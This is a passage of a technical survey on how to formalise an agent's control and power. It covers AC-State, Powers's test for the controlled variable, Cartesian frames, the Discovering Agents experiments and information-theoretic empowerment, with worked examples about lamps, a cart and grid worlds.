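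A method that looks only one step ahead can miss variables that the agent controls. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of six cells, painted red, green, blue, red, green, blue from left to right. It moves one cell left or right at each step and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. The colours before and after a single move are always enough to identify the move. Red to green means right, red to blue means left, and red to red means that the agent walked into the left-hand wall. A one-step method can therefore keep the colour and discard the position, although the agent controls its position. Over three steps, the colours are no longer enough, because the agent can go from the left-hand red cell to the other one by moving right, or make the return journey by moving left, and both appear as "red to red". To predict the first move, the method has to tell the two red cells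 apart.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the conditions for AC-State's guarantees. The endogenous states and the actions must be finite in number, the endogenous state must change deterministically, and the agent must explore well. The method must also look ahead at least as many steps as it takes to get between the two endogenous states that are furthest apart. *Sensorimotor World Models* says that none of the guarantees apply to its own method, which looks one step ahead and uses continuous states and actions.

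*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a simple example in which AC-State fails, and notes that a single process can have several valid splits. For example, suppose a lamp switches between lit and dark each time the agent presses a button, while a warning light blinks on and off by itself. "The lamp is lit" is a valid endogenous variable, but so is "the lamp matches the warning light", because its next value also depends only on its present value and on whether the agent presses. The agent's experience gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The warning light is exogenous in both splits, so the environmental variable is again better defined than the controllable one.

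AC-State also assumes that the exogenous state has no effect on the endogenous state, which is stricter than what Dietterich and colleagues required. The wind on the cart therefore fits neither state. It can't be exogenous because it pushes the cart, and it doesn't fit the endogenous state, which the agent should be able to steer.

Recent work has mostly kept that stricter assumption. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict the consequences of actions from images, divides the model's internal state into controllable and uncontrollable sections, and plans with only the controllable one. This protects the agent from distracting backgrounds, but an agent that planned this way in a real wind would ignore something it needed. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large comparison of methods for ignoring distractions, even describes the endogenous state as "task-relevant" and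 the exogenous state as irrelevant noise. That description is reasonable for a moving background but not for the wind when sailing, which is exogenous and highly relevant.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) keeps the uncontrollable variables in the problem and uses the fact that actions can't affect them. It presents two learning algorithms for problems whose description specifies which variables are controllable.

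Controllable variables are hardest to tell from environmental ones when there is no record of actions, as with most video on the internet. A latent action model takes pairs of frames and infers what action might have led from one to the next. *Segment to Focus* (2026) and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) both study how this inference fails when something other than the agent is moving in the picture. The inferred "action" should capture only the endogenous change, but a passing car also changes the picture, and without the true actions the model has little evidence of which change the agent caused.

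### The test for the controlled variable

Anyone who can interfere with a system can ask a different question, namely which variables it is regulating. William Powers, an engineer who developed a theory of behaviour as control, proposed a procedure for this that he called the test for the controlled variable. (His "controlled variable" is a regulated variable in the terms used here.)

The experimenter starts with a guess, for example that a driver is regulating the car's position in its lane. The experimenter then finds a disturbance that would shift the car by a known amount if nobody resisted, such as a gust of wind that would push it one metre. If the car moves the full metre, the guess is wrong. If it moves five centimetres, the experimenter looks for what cancelled the rest and finds the driver turning the wheel into the wind. Finally, the experimenter blocks the driver's view of the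 lane. If the driver was regulating lane position by sight, gusts should now push the car off course.

Simply watching the driver would be a poor substitute, as Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, showed with a very small model. A controller has an output O and tries to hold a variable P at zero in spite of a disturbance D:

dO/dt = −kP

P = O + D

The output directly affects P, and P directly affects how the output changes. The disturbance reaches the output only by way of P. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with k = 100 and a disturbance that varied slowly and at random, and found these correlations:

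| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and regulated variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and regulated variable | yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these runs as indistinguishable from zero. Correlation is therefore misleading here, because variables with a direct causal link show no correlation, while some without one are almost perfectly correlated.

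This happens because the controller works well enough to keep P close to zero. O therefore stays close to −D, which gives the −0.999. The remaining variation in P is proportional to O's rate of change. A quantity that ends where it started has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes each level as often going up as going down, so the contributions from rising and falling cancel.

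This cancellation would remain if k were slightly different. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that causal links leave some correlation behind, on the grounds that exact cancellation is very unlikely, but the purpose of a control system is to produce that cancellation.

A more sensitive statistic, such as mutual information, helps only when the data are sampled fast enough. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies at random and readings are taken at long intervals, the mutual information between voltage and current also falls to nearly zero. This matters for measuring power because the controller's output O and the variable P it regulates look almost unrelated in the recorded data, although a free choice of O could put P anywhere.

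Powers's test starts with a disturbance that there is good reason to expect will influence a variable, and treats the lack of a response as evidence that something is cancelling that influence. In Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance D varied about 23 times as much as the regulated variable P. Without a reason to expect an influence, an experimenter who imposed D and saw P barely change might conclude that D has no influence on P.

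A lack of response can have other causes. The disturbance may have missed its target, or the variable may be fixed in place. A ball in a bowl also resists being pushed. Kennaway distinguishes control systems from these cases by their use of an energy source to oppose disturbances. Under a constant push, the ball settles away from the centre by an amount proportional to the push, while the controller above brings P back to zero.

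The test can also identify the wrong variable. If a lane has the same width everywhere, a driver who holds a steady distance from the left-hand line also holds a steady distance from the right-hand line, so the experimenter can't tell from the driver's response to gusts which line the driver is watching. The experimenter could tell on a stretch where the lane widens. The test also finds only what a system is regulating at the time, so it would miss a desk lamp that the agent could control but leaves alone.

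### Cartesian frames

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's approach considers only the agent's options, not what the agent does or wants. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of one option from A and one from E. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

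Suppose each world records only whether the desk lamp is lit and whether the street lamp is lit. An agent that must set its switch without knowing the time can choose only from the first two rows of the table below, while an agent that can check the time first can choose from all four.

| Agent's option | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up | desk lamp only | both lamps |
| Switch down | neither lamp | street lamp only |
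| Up at night, down by day | neither lamp | both lamps |
| Up by day, down at night | desk lamp only | street lamp only |

An event is a set of worlds, such as all those in which the desk lamp is lit. Garrabrant's definitions can then be read off the table:

- An event is *ensurable* if it happens everywhere in at least one row.
- It is *preventable* if it happens nowhere in at least one row.
- It is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
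- It is *observable* if the agent can make any of its choices depend on it. For every two options a and b, there must be an option that gives the same world as a wherever the event happens and the same world as b wherever it doesn't.

"The desk lamp is lit" is controllable for either agent, because it is true everywhere in the "switch up" row and nowhere in the "switch down" row. "The street lamp is lit" is true in every night column and no day column, regardless of the row, so neither agent can ensure or prevent it. It is observable only for the agent with four rows, because only that agent can combine the night half of any row with the day half of any other.

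Observing the street lamp also lets the agent control more. "Exactly one lamp is lit" happens in one column of each of the first two rows, so an agent with only those rows can neither ensure nor prevent it. An agent that observes the street lamp also has the third row, which prevents it, and the last row, which ensures it. The scrambled lamp works the same way, with the hidden coin in place of the time of day. By this definition, the scrambled lamp is uncontrollable while the coin is hidden and becomes controllable if the agent sees the coin before moving the switch.

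If the environment has at least one option, no event can be both observable and controllable. Suppose an event is both. Because it is controllable, there is a row "always" in which it happens in every column and a row "never" in which it happens in none. Because it is observable, there is also a row that copies "never" wherever the event happens in that row and "always" wherever it doesn't. If the event happens in a given column of this row, the entry is copied from "never", so the event doesn't happen there. If it doesn't happen, the entry is copied from "always", so it does. Both cases are contradictory, so no such row can exist.

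An event is "observable" here if the agent can make all of its choices in the frame depend on it. Whether a lamp is lit isn't observable in a frame that includes the choice to switch it on, because the agent has to make that choice before it can see the result. People do see the lamps they switch on, but they can use what they see only in later choices. If an agent flips the switch on Monday, it can look at the lamp and act on what it sees on Tuesday. In a frame for Tuesday's choices, whether the lamp was lit on Monday is observable and no longer controllable.

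An agent with a single option can observe everything, because it has no two different choices to combine, but it controls nothing. Adding options can increase an agent's control but never reduce it. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver values the fast highway at 5 in any weather and the seaside road at 1, 5 or 7 depending on whether it is rainy, cloudy or sunny. If the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, they can then ensure a drive worth at least 6.

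Cartesian frames also make the level of description explicit. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same option. If the worlds recorded only the street lamp, "switch up" and "switch down" would have identical rows, and the agent would have no choice.

Frames handle noise badly. They have no probabilities, so one unlikely column can remove an agent's control. If a loose wire reverses the desk lamp one time in ten, "the desk lamp is lit" is no longer ensurable and falls into the same class as the coin lamp, although the switch and lamp still share 0.53 bits of mutual information. If a meteor strikes before the agent is born in even one column, the agent can't control anything.

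### Finding the agent by experiment

Cartesian frames, the Kalman decomposition and the learning methods all need someone to specify beforehand which choices belong to the agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to find this out by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

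The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3, so right is the better choice.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a "mechanism" variable that determines how it depends on the others. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual place of the cheese. The procedure has three stages.

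1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule responds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts to go left. It does the same if the ice usually carries it the opposite way.
2. Repeat the experiment with the links beyond the changed variable cut. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has nothing beyond it to cut, so the response to the cheese's usual place remains.
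3. Cut the link from the mouse's choice to its position. All the adjusting should stop, since the choice no longer makes any difference.

The output is a diagram that labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct if the experimenter can change every mechanism, agents respond optimally to every change, and nothing except a decision adapts in this way.

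The procedure wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent if they have exactly the same goal. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own goal only through another agent's reaction.

Powers's test would show that a thermostat regulates the temperature, but by the definition of Kenton and colleagues the thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a heater that cools. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to how actions affect the world, while the frozen policy generally does not.

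The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out. Each model is reasonable for someone interested in the variables it includes.

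*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, even though the two models are essentially the same. It proposes a graded measure that doesn't need these variables. A critic replying to the online summary of *Discovering Agents* added that no clear rule separates mechanisms from ordinary variables. The mouse changes its decision rule over many trials, but a person can change theirs after one conversation. This criticism seems fair if the method is meant to find agents nobody has thought of yet. It's less damaging if the method is meant to check a model someone has already drawn, which is how Kenton and colleagues mostly use it.

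### Does it matter where the boundary goes?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this dependence on the model much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to them. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice, which they call part of a reference frame.

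The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the model. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change, because a policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive but is also a fixed rule.

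Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed depends on a frame of reference as well, and people measure it without difficulty once they have agreed on one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a good frame. (One candidate, the frame that best predicts the system's behaviour, comes up again in the section on agency and prediction.)

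*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) uses an example to show what changes when the boundary between agent and environment moves. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the picture before processing it, and this step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. For many learning algorithms, the choice doesn't affect the program's behavior. It does change the "optimal value" of a situation, because two screens that differ at full size may look the same after shrinking. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, which the learner can't tell apart. If this inability counts as part of the agent, the environment contains two situations, and the learner's estimate of 0.5 is wrong for both. If it counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, and 0.5 is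 exactly right.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change conclusions about what the agent controls, so it is worth checking which conclusions still hold after the move. This depends a good deal on what changes sides.

Suppose the agent's action is now a command to a muscle in its hand, which pushes the cart one step later. The state gains a fourth variable, the force in the muscle. In the order position, velocity, muscle, wind, the columns for the rank test are now (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0). The rank is 3 out of 4, and the agent still can't control the wind. It needs three steps instead of two, but every variable stays in its class. If the hand sometimes went numb, the Cartesian frame would change, because it would gain a column for "numb" and the agent could no longer ensure anything that depends on the hand.

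Suppose a person uses a stick to press a switch that is out of reach. For the person and stick together, "the switch is pressed" is controllable. For the person alone, the stick is part of the environment, and if one of the environment's columns is "the stick snaps", the person can no longer ensure that the switch is pressed. Powers's test gives the same result wherever one draws the line between agent and environment, because the tip of the stick returns to the switch after a nudge, though the stick alone would not bring it back. The method of Kenton and colleagues identifies the person, not the stick, as the agent, because only the person adapts when the switch starts to work differently.

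Garrabrant and colleagues describe a corporation as one agent at one level of description and as many at another, with departments and individual staff as "subagents". Suppose a manager and an employee each have a switch, and a lamp is lit if either switch is on. Together they control the lamp. The manager alone can ensure that it is lit but can't ensure that it is off, because the employee might leave the other switch on. Moving the employee from the agent to the environment therefore changes whether the lamp is controllable, even though all the equipment works.

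An employee also differs from the wind because instructions and pay affect what the employee does, so the employee's switch isn't an environmental variable for the manager. It isn't controllable in Garrabrant's sense either if the employee can refuse. The method of Kenton and colleagues would normally find two agents with two utilities, since the employee adapts to changes in pay. If the employee cared about exactly what the manager cares about, the method would find only one agent. The same question arises when one program chooses actions using a second program's reward estimates. Kenton and colleagues accept both answers, counting two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

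Widening the agent's boundary can also turn environmental variables into controllable ones. The street lamp is environmental for the agent with the switch, but controllable for an agent that includes the engineer who sets the timer. The wind on the cart remains environmental for a team of any size that can only push the cart. It becomes controllable only if the boundary includes something that affects the wind.

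## Empowerment: power as the capacity of a channel from actions to observations

Given a boundary between an agent and its environment, the agent sends actions across it and receives observations back. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats this loop as a communication channel from the agent to itself. The agent puts information into the environment through its actions and later recovers some of it through its sensors. Its empowerment is the largest number of bits it can recover this way.

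One inspiration for empowerment came from board games. Good Othello players try to keep their "mobility", the number of moves open to them, high. Counting moves is too crude for agents in general, because different actions may have the same result and a single action may lead to more than one. Empowerment instead depends only on results that the agent can perceive. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

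### The definition

The agent performs n actions in a row and then reads its sensors. Its n-step empowerment is

𝔈 = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Oₜ₊ₙ)

where the A's are the actions and O is the observation that follows the last of them. This is the channel capacity from the first section, with the action sequence as input and the later observation as output. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. (If it can react to what it sees along the way, the calculation needs directed information, which the section on plasticity explains.)

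The probability of each observation given each action sequence has to come from interventions, and taking the maximum doesn't remove this requirement. The agent that always sets its switch up at dusk and down at dawn has no power over the street lamp, but a capacity calculated from the records would be 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues therefore calculate empowerment for an agent with "free will", removing the arrows from observations to actions in their diagram of the loop.

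Empowerment measures potential power, because its formula takes a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions and so doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, distinguish this potential from the change the agent actually makes. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has high potential empowerment, because many trails lead down. A hiker who takes different trails to different places has high effective empowerment.

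Defining empowerment by assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often would be simpler, but it can understate the agent's power, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) show in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last action leads to another. Equal use gives 0.08 bits of mutual information, although the agent can choose between two results and has an empowerment of 1 bit. Irreversible actions cause a similar problem. If an agent can either stay put or fall into a pit it can't leave, only one of its 32 five-step sequences keeps it out of the pit. Using all the sequences equally often gives 0.20 bits, while the empowerment is still 1 bit.

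### Counting outcomes when there is no noise

If every action sequence has exactly one result, calculating empowerment is a matter of counting. Mutual information is H(O) − H(O|A), and the second term is zero because the action sequence determines the observation. That leaves H(O), which is largest when all the reachable observations are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence for each observation and using those sequences equally often. With N reachable observations, therefore,

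𝔈 = log₂ N

Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it senses which cell it is in. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. There are 25 two-step action sequences, but they lead to only 13 different cells because some sequences, such as "north, east" and "east, north", end in the same place. The two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In general, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

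Walls reduce the count, because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

| Position | Cells in one step | Empowerment | Cells in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a long wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When actions have uncertain results, there is usually no simple formula for the best way to choose them. The standard method is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It works as follows, with logarithms to base 2.

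1. Give each action sequence a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all. None should be zero, because the algorithm can't raise a zero.
2. Work out how often each observation would occur overall, p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o | a).
3. Score each sequence by how much its own results differ from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)].
4. Take the average score, Σ p(a) d(a), as the current estimate of empowerment.
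5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

Sequences with distinctive results therefore gain probability at the expense of sequences whose results look like the average.

Take the desk lamp with the loose wire, which does the opposite of the switch one time in ten. If both switch positions start at 50%, the lamp is lit half the time overall. "Up" scores 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53, and "down" scores the same. Neither gains on the other, so the algorithm stops at once with an answer of 0.53 bits. Starting from 80% "up" shows it at work:

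| Round | Probability of "up" | Score of "up" | Score of "down" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.36 bits |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.50 bits |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.53 bits |

At the maximum, every action the agent uses has the same score, which equals the capacity. The best action probabilities can be unequal. For example, the failing bulb from the first section lights half the time with the switch up and never with it down, and both positions score 0.322 when the agent sets the switch up 40% of the time.

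Noise therefore lowers empowerment gradually. The faulty desk lamp has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, between 1 bit for a working lamp and 0 for a disconnected one. In a Cartesian frame, by contrast, a single unlikely fault put the desk lamp in the same class as the coin lamp.

### The four lamps

Over a single round, the desk lamp gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. The street lamp gives 0 bits, because at any given time it looks the same whatever the agent does. The coin lamp also gives 0 bits, since it is lit half the time with the switch in either position. An agent that watches all three lamps still has 1 bit, so the lamps it can't affect don't change its score.

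An agent with only one available action also has zero empowerment, however much its environment changes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) confirms this in a small system whose state keeps changing, where such an agent has zero empowerment over one, two and three steps.

In the scrambled lamp example, the agent's empowerment depends only on what it knows when it acts. It is 0 bits if the coin stays hidden and 1 bit if the agent sees the coin before setting the switch, which matches how a Cartesian frame treats the lamp.

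Salge and colleagues distinguish three versions of empowerment by how much the agent knows about the current state of the world. Context-free empowerment is for an agent that knows nothing about the state, and it uses a single channel averaged over all states. State-dependent empowerment uses a separate channel for each state r, which gives a value 𝔈(r), and one can average these values over the states. Contextual empowerment lies between the two, for an agent with partial information about the state. For example, someone might tell the agent how the hidden coin landed but get it wrong one time in ten. The agent's choice of lit or dark then fails one time in ten, just as with the loose wire.

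| What the agent knows about the coin | Version | Empowerment over the scrambled lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | context-free | 0 bits |
| A report that is right nine times in ten | contextual | 0.53 bits |
| How it landed | state-dependent | 1 bit |

The values always come in this order:

context-free ≤ contextual ≤ average state-dependent

For any fixed way of choosing actions, averaging several channels into one can lose information but cannot add any. An agent that knows more can also choose its actions differently in each context, which can raise the maximum but never lower it.

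Knowing the whole state is often unnecessary. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least information that still gives the full state-dependent value. For the scrambled lamp, the optimal context is how the coin landed, and the time of day would add nothing.

The scrambled lamp also scores 1 bit if the agent sees the coin only afterwards, together with the lamp. The agent still can't choose whether the lamp is lit, but it can choose whether the lamp is lit on heads and dark on tails, or the reverse, and seeing the coin lets it tell which of these happened. Empowerment measures how well the agent can tell the results of its actions apart, whether or not it knows in advance what those results will look like. This matters for predictive control.

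### Control energy and water-filling

Empowerment also applies to the linear systems of control theory, where it is computed from the controllability Gramian and measured in bits. Suppose the agent gives the cart two pushes from a known starting state and then reads its position and velocity. Each reading has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The pushes need a limit, because an agent with unlimited force could space the results so far apart that the noise would no longer matter. The usual limit is an upper bound P on the expected control energy, u(0)² + u(1)².

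The cart's two-step Gramian has eigenvalues of 2.62 and 0.38. Each belongs to one direction in the plane of position and velocity, and the two directions behave like separate noisy channels. If the agent spends P₁ on the first and P₂ on the second, the mutual information is

½ log₂(1 + 2.62P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.38P₂)

(These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of the matrix that takes pushes to final states. Salge and colleagues print the formula with the singular values themselves, which gives the right answer only if one reads them as already squared.)

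The best way to divide the budget is called water-filling, and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the solution. It works like pouring water into a tank whose floor has two levels, one for each direction, at heights of 1/2.62 = 0.38 and 1/0.38 = 2.62. The water is the agent's budget, and each direction gets energy equal to the depth of water above its part of the floor.

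With a budget of 2, the water rises to 2.38, which is below the higher floor. The agent therefore allocates the whole budget to the first direction, and its empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 2.62 × 2), or about 1.32 bits. The agent starts using the second direction once the budget exceeds about 2.24. With a budget of 10, the water rises to 6.5, so the agent allocates 6.12 to the first direction and 3.88 to the second. Its empowerment is about 2.70 bits, compared with 2.38 bits if it had put the whole budget into the first.

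The energy budget can change which of two machines is more powerful. A machine whose eigenvalues are both 1.2 has less empowerment than the cart with a budget of 2 (1.14 bits), but more with a budget of 10 (2.81 bits). With little energy, having one direction that responds strongly matters most, but with more energy it helps to have several that respond reasonably well. Salge and colleagues found the same effect in a model of a pendulum, where a larger budget changed which positions had the highest empowerment.

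Measuring power in bits solves some of the problems with controllability. Changing from metres to centimetres rescales the noise along with the signal, so the number of bits stays the same, whereas comparisons based on the smallest eigenvalue or the trace could reverse. Empowerment also distinguishes a weak influence from a strong one. The rank test counted the wind as controllable when the moving cart stirred the air slightly, but the agent's empowerment in that case is only about 0.00003 bits over three steps, with a budget of 10, the same noise as before and a sensor that reads only the wind.

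Unlike controllability in Kalman's sense, empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. With a budget of 2, an agent that reads both the cart's position and velocity has a two-step empowerment of 1.32 bits, while one that reads only velocity has 1.16 bits. An agent that reads only position has 0.79 bits, because the second push hasn't yet affected the cart's position when the agent takes its reading.

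Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, extend the method to nonlinear systems with weak actions. They calculate how much a small action at each moment would shift later states from the path the system would take if left alone. Water-filling applies to the resulting linear approximation. Their version can also leave a gap between the actions and the observations, or use a series of later states as the observation.

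### How far ahead to look

The horizon n is a free choice, and the results depend heavily on it. An agent in the middle of a closed 3×3 room has the same one-step empowerment as an agent on an open grid, 2.32 bits. Their two-step empowerment differs because the first agent can reach 9 cells and the second 13.

A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for each cell of a 100-cell maze. It ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits over one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits over ten. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. This fairly describes how much the agent could eventually do, but it no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that can do anything have no reason to prefer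 one situation to another.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes summing empowerment over several horizons, with less weight on longer ones. The short horizons then still distinguish the positions when the long ones don't. This makes the choice of horizon less abrupt, though someone still has to choose how quickly the weights fall.

In some systems, the dynamics suggest a horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) shows that the capacity of a linear system can level off as the horizon grows, because the effects of old inputs fade. Take the room from the section on controllability that keeps 50% of its extra warmth each hour. With noise of variance 1 and a total energy budget of 3, the agent's empowerment over the temperature is 1 bit after one hour and 1.12 bits after two,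 and it never exceeds 1.16 bits, so looking more than a few hours ahead makes almost no difference. The room that keeps 90% also starts at 1 bit but levels off much later, at 2.03 bits. The cart's dynamics don't suggest a horizon, because it has no friction and the effect of a push never fades.

### What the sensors can tell apart

Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as its actions. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes observation empowerment, which uses what the agent sees, from state empowerment, which uses the full state of the world. In a deterministic world, the two are equal only if the sensors give a different reading for each final state the agent would use.

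Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a box on the grid that the agent can push. Suppose the box is immediately east of the agent. In two steps the agent can reach the same 13 cells as before, so if it sees only its own position, its empowerment is still 3.70 bits. If it has the same actions but also sees the box, it can tell "stay, stay" from "east, west", because the second sequence leaves the box one cell further away. It can distinguish 16 results in all, so its empowerment is exactly 4 bits.

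Under this definition, better eyesight can increase an agent's power over a box, which seems odd. Klyubin and colleagues reply that they set out to measure control from the agent's point of view, and an agent can't deliberately use an effect it never perceives. State empowerment leaves perception out. An outsider assessing how much damage a machine could do would probably prefer that version, because a machine can cause effects it can't see.

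Including too much in the observation is also a problem. If an agent's observation includes its memory of how it set the switch, it has 1 bit of empowerment even when the lamp isn't plugged in. With longer action sequences, the agent can tell them all apart by memory alone, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. A measure of power over the lamp has to leave the agent's memory of its own actions out of the observation.

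Continuous variables need some limit on precision, because an exact reading could carry infinitely many bits. Rounding is the obvious way to set one, but it can make empowerment differ between positions that are otherwise equivalent. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and observes its position rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, a step to the left changes the rounded value and a step to the right doesn't, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. At 1.0, neither step changes the rounded value, so it has none.

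Adding noise avoids these artificial boundaries. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that for deterministic systems the assumed amount of noise shifts every state's score equally, so it doesn't affect which state scores highest. This is approximately true when the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions, but not in general. Dividing the noise variance by five has the same effect on empowerment as raising the budget from 2 to 10, which reversed the ranking of the cart and its rival.

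### Credit for trivial differences

A more basic objection is that empowerment counts every distinguishable result equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The person has one of four possible goals.

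- The first interface is a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- The second interface lets the person achieve whichever goal they have. They can achieve one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the useless board rather than the useful interface. Counting whole histories widens the gap in empowerment between the two, but the board still gives more when only the final state counts. It can end up in 64 different arrangements, which is 6 bits, while the useful interface has five possible endings, or 2.32 bits.

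Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds, an agent can have any number of distinguishable options whose results all fall within an arbitrarily small region. The agent's empowerment grows without limit as the number of options increases, but any reward that varies smoothly is almost the same for every option.

One partial reply is that low empowerment rules out the power to reliably achieve any of several mutually exclusive goals, even though high empowerment doesn't establish it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that empowerment is always at least as large as the information that events carry about which goal the person was pursuing. Someone who can reliably achieve any of four mutually exclusive goals must therefore have at least 2 bits of empowerment.

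Ji and colleagues themselves give the other reply, which applies to worlds with a finite number of states. Suppose each state gets an independent random reward, and the agent learns the rewards before it chooses among its options. If the rewards are equally spread, the average reward the agent can obtain is at least a fixed multiple of the information its options carry about future states. This supports the intuition that empowerment is useful for goals that aren't known yet.

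However, a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the state with more empowerment is the better one. Ji and colleagues compare a state that leads reliably to either of two places with a state that leads less reliably to any of three. The first has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward. The guarantee also fails if the rewards tend to vary in ways that the agent can't influence. (Turner and colleagues' counterexamples come up in the section on achieving many goals.)

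For these reasons, bits of empowerment seem best suited to comparing situations in which the distinguishable results matter about equally. Restricting the observation to things that someone cares about would remove the useless switches from the score, but it would also bring in a judgement about value, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

### The cost of computing it

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. In Jung and colleagues' method for continuous states, the computation in each round of Blahut–Arimoto grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues note that this made the method too slow for a robot to run while acting.

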